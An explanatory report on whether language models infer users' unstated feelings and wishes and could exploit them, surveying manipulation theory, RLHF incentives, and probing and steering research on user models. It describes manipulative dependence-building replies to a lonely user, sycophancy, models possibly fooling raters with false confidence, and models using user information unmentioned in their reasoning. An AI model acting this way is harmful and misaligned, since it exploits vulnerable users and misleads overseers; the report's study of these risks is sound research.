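# Language models that exploit people's unstated thoughts and feelings

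## What the worry is and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people now ask them about money, health, work and their private lives. People's phrasing and choice of topic can suggest loneliness, doubt or a wish for agreement that they haven't stated, and a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing may pick up these signs. The worry is that if developers also train the model to win approval, or to keep people using it, it will learn to act on these signs against the person's interests.

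A user might write "I feel like I have no one to talk to". Most readers would hear a wish for company in that sentence, though the user does not state it. The wish is an unstated state, which is something a person thinks, feels, wants or believes at a given moment but has not put into words. A language model could respond to the wish by asking whom the user used to see and offering help with a message to an old friend. It could also reply just as warmly but offer company at any hour, remark that other people can be hard work for someone so introverted, and close with a question that could easily start another hour of chat.

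Both replies rest on the same guess about the user. The guess itself is hard to object to, since a good friend would also hear loneliness in the user's sentence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly identical case, in which the dependence-building reply offers the chatbot as "the one place you come to" and gives the user's introversion as the reason.

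The keep-talking reply can become a regular feature of a product only if all three of the following conditions hold. The model must infer the person's unstated state, its training objective must reward using that inference to keep them talking, and the reply must influence the person, who might instead find it cloying and call a friend. The following sections examine each condition separately because evidence for one does not establish the others. For example, a model could read moods well without being rewarded for exploiting them, or its developers could reward long conversations when it guesses moods too poorly to tailor its replies.

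Companies drew inferences of this sort before there were chatbots. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) cites a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could tell from posts and pictures when teenagers felt "stressed" or "defeated". Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements at them, but did not deny that it could. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes what conversation adds. A chatbot can adjust its approach after every answer and, over a long exchange, influence someone in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what it writes.

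### How training shapes a reply

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, the adjustment reduces the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the text, where x_t is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it based on the preceding tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the token that comes next. *Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) counts this self-supervised learning, along with a network design called the transformer, among the advances behind models that could translate, summarise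 and reason without being taught each task.

Some of what people write, including in novels, is manipulative. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) regards imitation of such text as the simplest way a language model could come to manipulate anyone, and adds that developers would struggle to filter the text out because it is often subtle. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in *AI Deception* (2023), expects an AI much smarter than people to be very good at manipulation "because it would have learned that from us". But pretraining alone does not favour one outcome over another for the lonely user. A merely pretrained model would write the keep-talking reply wherever the preceding text made it likely, such as in a story about a possessive friend.

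Developers then fine-tune the model. The most relevant method here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's replies and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. The second model outputs a number called the reward, and further training pushes the language model to increase it. If x is the user's message, y a reply and r(x, y) the reward, the goal of training is to maximize the average r of the model's replies, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model as it was before this training.

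Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is 0.6 for the reply about the old friend and 0.8 for the reply that keeps the user talking, and that the language model starts out writing each half the time. Its average reward is 0.7. The average rises as the model writes the keep-talking reply more often, reaching 0.8 when it writes nothing else. Whether the user ever contacted the friend doesn't affect this average unless someone has found a way to include it in the ratings. But raters could just as well see through the keep-talking reply and mark it down, in which case the same procedure would train the model to stop writing it.

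Optimising an output in training means only that developers change the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The model need not want a high score, and after release it usually receives no score at all, though it keeps the habits that past scoring produced. Instructing a deployed model to pursue a goal is different because it changes no parameters. The operator, meaning the company that builds a product on the model, can place a system prompt before the conversation, a block of text that the user normally does not see, and use it to instruct the assistant to keep people in the app. The model then pursues that goal because the instruction is in its prompt and fine-tuning has made it follow instructions.

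### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle reviews the main candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, version of March 2026) and finds problems with each. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides hypnosis, but a loose reading would include dressing up for a job interview. A second account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator induces a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation. This account fits Iago but leaves out nagging and peer pressure. A third defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which includes nagging but leaves out pure misdirection. In 2025, Noggle proposed that manipulation always works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state,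 and pressure induces a choice that the person makes against her own better judgement. He grants that the claim about pressure may not convince everyone.

Susser and colleagues stay close to the trickery account but make hiddenness central. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. The person must be unaware of the influence and unable to become aware of it easily. People who discover it afterwards feel played. This definition makes an openly applied guilt trip a failed attempt at manipulation, which is somewhat strained because open guilt trips often succeed.

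El-Sayed and colleagues offer the most workable definition of manipulation for a model's text, because it looks at the output and its likely effect. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do, by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Rational persuasion aims to influence people through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. For example, a chatbot might tell the lonely user that regular contact tends to help and that a brother he mentioned lives nearby, which are reasons he can weigh and reject. He must also be able to understand the reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues count arguments in jargon that the listener cannot follow as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

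Whether an appeal to feeling is manipulative depends on whether the feeling gets in the way of judging the situation. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet works on the emotions, but few people would call it manipulative, and nobody could answer the lonely user decently with facts alone. The remark that people are hard work for someone so introverted presents a fear the user may already have as a fact about his character, just when he is deciding whether to call anyone.

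Deception is the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief. If the chatbot claims to have missed the user all day, it deceives him. But the reply meant to keep him talking can work without saying anything false, and even a true statement can mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps someone off a plane by mentioning real, recent crashes.

Coercion narrows a person's options but leaves their reasoning intact. An app that threatened to delete a user's saved conversations if he stayed away for a week would coerce him, and he would know he was being coerced.

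Nudging is the hardest kind of influence to classify as manipulative or not. A nudge is a deliberate change in how a choice is laid out, meant to steer people without forbidding anything. Susser and colleagues accept nutrition labels, which help people think, but they find it plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified, for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level. A chatbot that ends every message with a ready-made next question is rather like that cafeteria. There is no consensus on nudges, and a definition of manipulation that made them easy to classify would probably be too crude.

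Real influence can also mix fair persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames clients about their bodies in the same session. They also discuss personalisation, which means changing an output to fit what is known or inferred about the person who receives it. In itself, this does little harm to anyone's reasoning. Someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to burnout. But personalisation strengthens manipulation as well as fair persuasion. Scare tactics, for instance, work better on people prone to anxiety. This is why one reply to the lonely user can be acceptable and the other not, even though both use the same inference.

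### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Whether a user who has just read the keep-talking reply has already been harmed depends on what counts as harm. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which lies in how an influence works on someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which lies in what happens afterwards. Manipulation involves process harm by definition, whether or not it ends badly. If the chatbot plays on the user's guilt until he calls his sister, the process is faulty even if the call does him a lot of good. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still end badly. For example, the chatbot might give the user excellent reasons to write to his old friend, who then turns out to be cruel. The persuasion was sound, but a fact was missing.

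*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a manipulated person can remain fully autonomous, so anyone who says a technology deprives people of autonomy has to show it by experiment. Noggle gives a case that also separates manipulation from lost autonomy. A woman has decided, on reflection, to leave an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her out of going back. The manipulation seems to increase her autonomy, yet many would still say that the friend should have found another way if there was one. This suggests that the fault in the process is not only a matter of autonomy. The reply seriously weakens the sweeping claim that manipulation takes away people's autonomy, but it does not challenge the narrower claim that manipulation interferes with reasoning.

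The distinction between process harm and outcome harm matters when testing a model. Testers can look for manipulative wording before release, but outcomes vary from person to person. Advice to count calories, for example, helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the two separately. They use manipulative cues in the model's messages as a proxy for process harm, and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the changes. The European Union's AI Act is concerned with outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues read its Article 5 as banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where significant harm results or is likely.

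### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Susser and colleagues include the word "intentionally" in their definition of manipulation. If a language model has no intentions, then by that definition the keep-talking reply doesn't manipulate anyone, however well it works, unless someone at the company meant it to.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes an imaginary case in which people seem to be manipulated without a human manipulator. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos that will interest people, and measures interest by how long they watch. Without anyone planning it, the algorithm ends up serving propaganda for insurrection, because both the people who like it and the people who are appalled by it keep watching.

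Removing intention from the definition without replacing it makes the definition too broad. In an example from the same essay, Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who resembles the ex-partner he used to drink with and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's face has affected him in a way that bypasses his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated anyone. The essay therefore adds the requirement that the behaviour must be there partly because it tends to influence people in that way. This rules out the stranger's face but still covers the algorithm's choice of videos, because the videos are there as a result of their hold on viewers.

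The requirement fits language models fairly well. If training rewarded long conversations, and replies that foster dependence lengthened them by discouraging reflection, then that effect on people helps explain why the model writes such replies. Imitation is a less clear case, because a model that copies a possessive character from a novel may produce the same words even if training never favoured their effect on a reader.

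Other philosophers still define manipulation partly by a mental state, but a weaker one. Michael Klenk holds that manipulators are careless, in that they choose a method of influence without regard to whether it shows the other person any reasons. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* presents a functional version of this view, in which a website's design can serve a purpose that no individual or group intended. Noggle adds that the carelessness could lie with the designers, who did not do enough to keep manipulation out. This is attractive for assigning blame, but it makes whether a reply counts as manipulative depend on how diligent an engineer was months earlier, even though the reply influences its reader in the same way regardless.

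Carroll and colleagues break the dispute into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and show the problems with using each as a test. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. They draw this as a causal diagram, with arrows leading from the system's action to its reward. If a path passes through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to control that state. For the lonely user, the path might run from the reply to his attachment, then to the length of the conversation, and then to the reward. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because training may be too short, or the data too limited, for the model to find it.

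As they use the word, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness. The intent requirement is meant to screen out accidents. During training a system may try actions more or less at random, and without the requirement, stumbling once on an action that was covert, harmful and well rewarded would count as manipulation. But intent is hard to measure. One proposal they discuss counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the system's own picture of the world and its goals. In a language model, both are hard to find in the parameters, if they are there at all.

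Covertness looks more promising, and Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, people who know about an influence are persuaded if they go along with it and coerced if they object. Noggle's nagging teenager doesn't fit either description well. It is also unclear what has to stay hidden. The lonely user may know that a company profits from his attention and still not notice how the closing question affects his evening. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster (2026)* requires the objective itself to be hidden from the user, so its definition would not cover a company that announced that it wanted longer conversations. *Strengthening the EU AI Act (2023)* treats covertness as a good proxy that can sometimes backfire, which seems about right.

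Judging whether a chatbot harmed someone means comparing how they are now with how they would otherwise have been. When the supposed harm is a change of mind, the right comparison is open to dispute. A user's loneliness, for example, would have changed over a month even without a chatbot. Calling all intentional influence manipulative doesn't solve the problem, because a tutoring program is meant to change what its students believe, and that isn't manipulation.

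Here manipulation means influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, rather than by giving reasons the person can examine. The model need not intend it. Covertness is a common sign of manipulation but not a requirement, and whether the outcome is harmful is a separate question. A drawback of this definition is that a single stray reply can qualify, and we can learn little about a model from one such reply. Judging the model requires knowing how often the behaviour occurs and whether training favoured it because of its effect on people. Tarsney gives an independent reason to err on the strict side, arguing in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

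### Told to manipulate, or trained into it

The lonely user cannot tell from the reply why the model encouraged him to keep talking. The operator may have asked for this in the system prompt. In that case the operator is using the model as a tool to exploit him, and the intent that philosophers look for is easy to find. Or the model may write this way without anyone asking, because similar replies scored well in training. A well-meaning operator could then release a model that behaves this way without knowing about it.

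Most experiments on people test influence that the model was instructed to exert, because researchers can control it. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 participants talk with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about everyday questions, including feeling lonely. The prompts gave the model a harmful hidden aim, a helpful hidden aim or no hidden aim, and either included or left out a profile of the participant. This design can show whether the influence works, but not that training would have produced the behaviour, since the researchers wrote it into the prompt.

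Akbulut and colleagues come closer to testing this worry. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative cues in pursuit of a covert goal. In another, they gave it the covert goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation, but didn't specify how to pursue the goal. Any manipulative cues in the second condition therefore came from the model, although the researchers still supplied the goal.

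The learned kind can arise without a covert goal in the prompt. Carroll and colleagues argue that RLHF, without further constraints, probably gives a model an incentive to obtain approval by any available means, including manipulation. As an example, they suggest that the confident tone models often keep when they are wrong may have fooled the people who rated the replies. The example is plausible, but in 2023 they did not claim to have demonstrated that this happens.

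The two kinds also call for different remedies. A rule against manipulative system prompts would stop an operator who wants to exploit lonely customers, but it would do nothing about a model that learned to exploit them from the ratings used in its training. A company that trains its model to increase time spent in the app, without thinking much further, falls between the two kinds. It chose what to reward, although nobody there told the model to discourage users from calling a friend.

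## How a model comes to represent the person it is talking to

An operator can instruct a model to keep lonely people talking, and training can reward replies that do so. But the model can single out lonely users only if its internal computations differ when the user is lonely. Researchers look for such differences in the numbers a model computes while it processes a message. They have repeatedly found them for gender, age and other lasting traits. Moods and wishes matter more for this kind of exploitation, but fewer people have studied them and the results are harder to interpret.

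### Why predicting text rewards guesses about the writer

In pretraining, a model only has to give the actual next token a high probability, but that token often depends on who is writing and in what mood. A frustrated customer will phrase things differently from a satisfied one, as Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a reference and he has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions. A model can't continue that story well without some representation of what both of them want. The same is true of a web forum thread, where the participants are real people.

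Let x be the text so far, y a possible next word, and z something the writer has not stated, such as whether he is lonely. An ideal predictor would use

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z | x),

which means estimating from the text how likely each value of z is, and averaging the predictions accordingly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at some point in a post about the weekend a lonely writer would continue with "alone" 30% of the time and any other writer 5% of the time. A model that treated half of all writers as lonely would give the word a probability of 0.175. If the earlier text makes loneliness 90% likely, a model that took account of this would give it 0.275. When "alone" does come next, the loss −log p falls from 1.74 to 1.29. When another word comes next the better-informed model does slightly worse, but over many such posts it comes out ahead. The training text never has to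 state that anyone was lonely.

The formula describes what a perfect predictor would achieve, but a real network might link certain phrases directly to certain continuations without forming any estimate of the writer that it could use elsewhere. Only experiments on the network can show whether it forms such an estimate.

The estimates models form about a user seem to reflect associations in their training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, could check this for OLMo, a small model, because its training text is public. They counted how often the text associates each occupation with women and compared this with the gender the model inferred for a user in that occupation. The correlation was 0.80 for occupations and 0.78 for sports. The training text seems the most likely source, though they stress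 that a correlation doesn't prove the text caused the estimates.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning with RLHF also naturally leads to user models, because a reply tailored to the person judging it tends to earn a higher reward. Here, a user model is the information that a language model has inferred about its current user and holds in its activations.

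### Reading an estimate and changing it

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adds an amount to each number. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, has 24 layers and uses vectors of 2,880 numbers. Usually no single number represents the user's age or mood, so researchers look for a weighted combination that does.

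Their usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one attribute from the activations. To build one for gender, researchers collect conversations in which they know the user's gender, run the model on each, and record the activation vector h at one layer, often at the last token. They then fit a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b, so that the estimate

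σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

comes out near 1 for women and near 0 for men. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of 0 gives 0.5. The language model itself does not change during any of this. Finally, the researchers try the probe on conversations they kept out of the fitting, and repeat the process at other layers to find where it works best.

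A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. If a user mentions a husband, for example, traces of that clue may survive there without affecting the reply. A 2025 forum post, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, reports that the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, encoded the user's age, but the model was poor at acknowledging it or acting on it.

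Steering tests whether the model uses the information. While the model writes, researchers replace h with h + α·w, where α sets the size of the push, and see how the output changes. In the Llama experiment, steering towards the user's actual age group made the model better at stating the age and acting on it, and steering the other way made it worse. A changed reply doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction to the same degree. A big enough push in almost any direction disturbs the output, so careful researchers also test a random push of equal size.

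### Traits that last

An early demonstration was TalkTuner, a 2024 prototype built on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters. Its developers trained probes for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on conversations written by language models, and the probes recovered all four well above chance. Steering the model's representation of the user also changed its replies. If the developers steered it towards a user of lower socioeconomic status, for example, the model might leave more expensive flights out of its travel suggestions. TalkTuner displayed the four estimates on a dashboard beside the chat and let people change them. In a small user study, people liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control, and the dashboard helped them notice biased answers. These results suggest the dashboard was useful, but they don't show that its estimates were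 accurate.

Much the same group extended the work to several open-weight chatbots, whose parameters anyone can download. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 workshop paper, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions in the activations for the same four attributes and used causal mediation analysis to test whether these directions affect the replies. This analysis estimates how much of a cue's effect on the reply passes through the suspected direction. If a user mentions grandchildren, the reply may change because the model's estimate of the user's age has gone up, or simply because the word makes certain topics more likely. Chen and colleagues say such confounding variables make the measurement delicate, but they conclude that the user model probably helps determine the reply.

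People rarely tell a chatbot their race or income, so indirect cues are a more informative test. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained probes on 2,500 artificial conversations in which the user explicitly stated their gender, race and class. Each conversation also described someone else, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that a probe couldn't succeed by reacting to any mention of wealth. They then applied the probes to messages that gave only a name or an occupation, and the directions learned from explicit statements also responded to these hints. With Magistral, a French model, the gender probe ranked a typical woman's first name above a typical man's about 99% of the time. With Qwen3 14B, a Chinese model, the probe's gender scores for occupations had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the share of women in those occupations in the United States.

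These guesses can affect the advice a model gives. GPT-5, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect, refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then added a note about the user's favourite sports to the prompt, as a chatbot's memory feature might, and asked it to choose between two occupations. It recommended the stereotypically male one in 82.7% of cases when the sports were associated with men, and in 62.5% when they were associated with women.

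Asking a model what it has guessed about a user is a poor way to find out. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) put stereotyped content into conversations and then asked the models directly about the user's demographics. The models mentioned the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of cases, but probes showed that the content had significantly shifted their internal representation of the user.

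### What the model takes the user to be

A user model can be wrong about the user and still shape the replies. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a language model may answer in euros, though the user could be a Texan on holiday. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce call the assumption behind such an answer a revealed belief. They hold that a good readout of the user model should match the revealed belief even when it is false, and that changing the readout should change the language model's answers accordingly.

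The researchers trained a second language model to answer questions about the activations of Llama-3.1. On real conversations, its answers about the user's gender matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than they matched what people had reported about themselves. The researchers could make this comparison only for gender, and only with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. For other attributes, and for the 70-billion-parameter version, every question they tried biased the answer. For instance, when they asked for a story about the user, Llama nearly always made the character female.

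Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, jointly learn how to read the user model and how to change it. They show a conversation to one copy of a language model and take its activation vector h. A matrix A compresses h from 4,096 numbers to a user vector v = Ah of 128. A second copy then answers a multiple-choice question about the user without seeing the conversation. A matrix B adds Bv to its activations while it answers, so v is its only source of information about that particular user. Training adjusts only A and B, to bring the second copy's answer probabilities as close as possible to those the model gives after reading the whole conversation.

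In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with this vector flipped 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random vector of equal size. It also flipped 37% of answers about other attributes, which it wasn't meant to change. When Holmov and colleagues changed the model's estimate of whether the user meant well, it refused harmful requests less often, so its representation of the user affected more than tone.

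Their results also cast doubt on experiments with artificial cues. Probes trained on such cues scored 0.99 out of 1 on new examples of the same kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70. The scores on the two kinds of text aren't fully comparable, because the correct answer was the inserted cue for the artificial examples and the model's own multiple-choice answer for the natural conversations. Still, a near-perfect score on people who announce their gender is weak evidence about what a model infers when people don't mention it.

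The user vectors were mostly alike across users. Their average describes a default user who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning. Holmov and colleagues estimate that about 20% of a user vector is specific to the individual. A model may therefore have a fairly detailed picture of a user, little of which is based on that person.

### Moods and wishes

Much less of the evidence concerns states that can change during a conversation, such as loneliness, than stable traits such as age. Holmov and colleagues do include perceived emotional state among their 13 attributes, with options such as stressed, sad and excited, but not lonely. Another attribute is whether the user is looking for truth or for confirmation, which comes close to a wish for agreement. The 78% is an average over all the attributes, so it doesn't show how well the method works for mood.

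A forum post from August 2026 describes experiments with a mood probe in Llama-3.2-3B, a model far smaller than commercial chatbots. The writer took 48 neutral messages and changed one feature at a time, such as slang, punctuation or an emoji, to produce 520 pairs of messages. Adding an emoji changed the mood reading in half of the relevant pairs and the gender reading in 15%, always from male to female. Three other open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, showed a similar overall pattern.

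Readings from both probes need careful interpretation. The gender probe gave a neutral message a 0.94 chance of coming from a man, which corresponds to a total of about 2.75 before σ is applied. The phrase "mum of three" lowered the total by 2.75, to about zero, which gives a reading of 0.5. The phrase counted as evidence for a woman, but only enough to cancel the probe's default towards a man. The mood probe had a worse problem, because it only partly distinguished the user's own emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation. It might well classify a cheerful user as sad if they summarised a sad film.

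Sofroniew and colleagues examined whose emotion a probe detects in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find a direction for each emotion, they had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all of them. The directions were also active for messages that imply an emotion without naming it. A message about a dog that died that morning activated "sad", and one about an eviction notice after 18 months without work activated "desperate".

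An active emotion direction does not necessarily represent what the user feels. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Raising the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams strongly activated the "terrified" direction, though the user's cheerful wording stayed the same. The direction reflected the danger of the situation, which the user hadn't noticed.

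To separate the two speakers, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues in which the human's and the assistant's emotions were chosen independently. They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. The two sets were nearly at right angles, so activity along one gives almost no information about activity along the other. Claude therefore represents the user's emotion separately from the assistant's while it writes its reply. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant, and the same pattern appeared when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". This fits the idea that models learn to follow people's feelings by predicting stories and conversations, and then treat the user as another character.

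The same experiments did not find a lasting record of each person's mood. One probe identified emotions that characters were hiding, choosing correctly among 15 emotions 76% of the time, compared with under 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. The emotion directions mostly track the feeling relevant to the next few words. When a text mentioned a person again, the direction for that person's emotion reactivated, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens. If a lonely user discussed recipes for an hour, the model might carry no continuous signal of his loneliness, but when he later mentioned eating alone, it could still recover that loneliness from his first message.

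It is less clear how much the user's emotion, rather than the assistant's, determines the reply. Steering with the story-based directions changed which activities Claude preferred, but those directions resemble the ones for the present speaker more than those for the other party. The experiment is good evidence that emotion concepts affect behaviour, but it doesn't show what would happen if one changed only the model's estimate of how lonely the user is.

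Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tested models' inferences about users' wishes more directly by asking models what a user was probably looking for, in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Given a message from someone who felt left out because a friend hadn't invited her to a wedding, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of 0.5 to hurt and a wish for validation, 0.3 to a wish for an explanation, and 0.2 to anger and a wish for empathy. Across messages about personal problems and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in the models' answers.

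They also had the models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, including whether the user wanted emotional support, companionship or information, and trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations. Steering the activations along the probes' directions changed how readily the models affirmed the user, mostly as expected, but strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the replies more sycophantic. Either the models represent users who want objectivity in an unexpected way, or that probe had detected something other than this assumption.

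This is the closest evidence to the case of the lonely user, because it concerns an unstated wish and includes a test of whether the model acts on it. It also shows that the model's guess about the user can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that people expect objective information more often from an AI than from another person when asking the same question. They suggest that models trained on conversations between people miss this difference and reassure users who wanted information. A model could therefore flatter someone without any accurate insight into his weaknesses, because it had misread him.

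### What is known about large closed models

Most of the work on activations uses open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Outsiders can't train probes on a closed model, because its developer doesn't publish the parameters. Anthropic's study of its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is an exception, but other researchers can't repeat it without the company's help.

Outsiders can still observe behaviour. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave 24 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the name and email address of a well-known Anthropic researcher. When predicting their own behaviour, 22 of the 24 stated lower confidence to her than to ordinary users. The behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 shifted even though fewer than 2% of their reasoning traces mentioned who the user was. The effects were mostly small. The study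 shows that large models use information about a user without mentioning it, but because the models were told the name outright, it doesn't show how well they infer a hidden mood.

A follow-up to the forum post on mood compared what GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 inferred about users with what they used in their answers. It first found that steering small open models towards a higher socioeconomic status raised the salaries they recommended by 141%. The large models adjusted their recommendations less. Over several turns, one imaginary user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating a flat. Gemini recommended almost the same salary to both, about $147,500 and $145,000, although when asked afterwards it estimated the first user's income at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at roughly $85,000. But when users asked for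 books, a message with emojis and exclamation marks drew more romances, and a blunt one drew more science fiction and thrillers.

The writer guesses that fine-tuning has trained these models to ignore such inferences where using them would look like discrimination, and to use them where it would pass for personalisation. This remains a guess, because the experiments were informal and changed the wording along with the user's apparent identity. If it is right, it is not very reassuring for the lonely user, because a reply that takes account of his loneliness looks like good personalisation, and nothing obvious would stop the model from using the inference.

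The worry depends first on a model being able to infer what a user thinks or feels but hasn't said. There is therefore good evidence that open models can infer lasting traits, and more tentative evidence for moods and wishes. For large closed models, nobody outside the companies can yet say whether a warm reply to the lonely user depends on an estimate of his loneliness or only on the kind of words he used. We also don't know whether such an estimate grows more detailed over months of conversation, now that chatbots keep notes on their users.

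## How accurately models read unspoken thoughts, and training that improves it

A model's internal estimate of a user's mood can be wrong. Researchers can check a guess about someone's age against a birth certificate, but they have no comparable record of a passing wish or doubt. Studies of how well models read people therefore use one of three substitutes for the correct answer, and what the results mean depends largely on which one they use.

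Psychologists have long used invented stories to test theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and to predict behaviour from them. Questions about these stories have correct answers because the writer decides what each character knows. In the best-known story, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Such stories test whether a model can keep track of who knows what, but not whether it can read its user's thoughts. The model's training text may also include many versions of the Sally story.

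Self-reports come from real users and can include things they would never type to a chatbot, but the reports leave out whatever people don't notice about themselves or prefer not to write down.

To simulate a user, a program generates a state of mind and then a message to go with it, so researchers know the state exactly and can produce as many examples as they like. But the state is a language model's idea of a person, so a model could become very good at reading simulated users and stay mediocre with real ones.

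### What users thought while they chatted

Jin, Li and colleagues (May 2026) collected the largest set of self-reports in *ThoughtTrace*. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After a tutorial and a short quiz, each participant chose two everyday tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of twenty language models, and participants didn't know which. As they chatted, they recorded their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the replies in notes the chatbot never saw. The dataset contains 2,155 conversations, with 17,058 messages and 10,174 recorded thoughts.

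The notes often contain things the messages leave out. One person asked a routine question about preparing for a trip, and their note showed that they were an inexperienced traveller and anxious about going abroad. Jin and colleagues had a language model score how much of each thought the user's messages already expressed, from 1 for nothing to 5 for everything. The average was 3.22 for reasons and 2.00 for reactions.

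The researchers then asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to infer the thoughts from the conversation. For reactions, the models could also see the user's next message if there was one. A language model rated how closely each guess matched the user's own note, using a similar five-point scale on which 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The three models averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions.

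GPT-5.4 and Gemini made some errors by treating a user's next message as if it showed how the user felt about the previous reply. One user who wanted a quick meal before the gym got a suggestion that involved a microwave, and replied that they didn't have one. GPT-5.4 inferred that the user was partly dissatisfied, but the user had noted that it was "a really good answer". Another user asked for a three-day workout plan and privately resented the nutrition advice and tips that came with it, but then asked for a diet plan. Gemini inferred that this user was satisfied. People often ask for more after a reply that annoyed them, and point out problems with one they liked.

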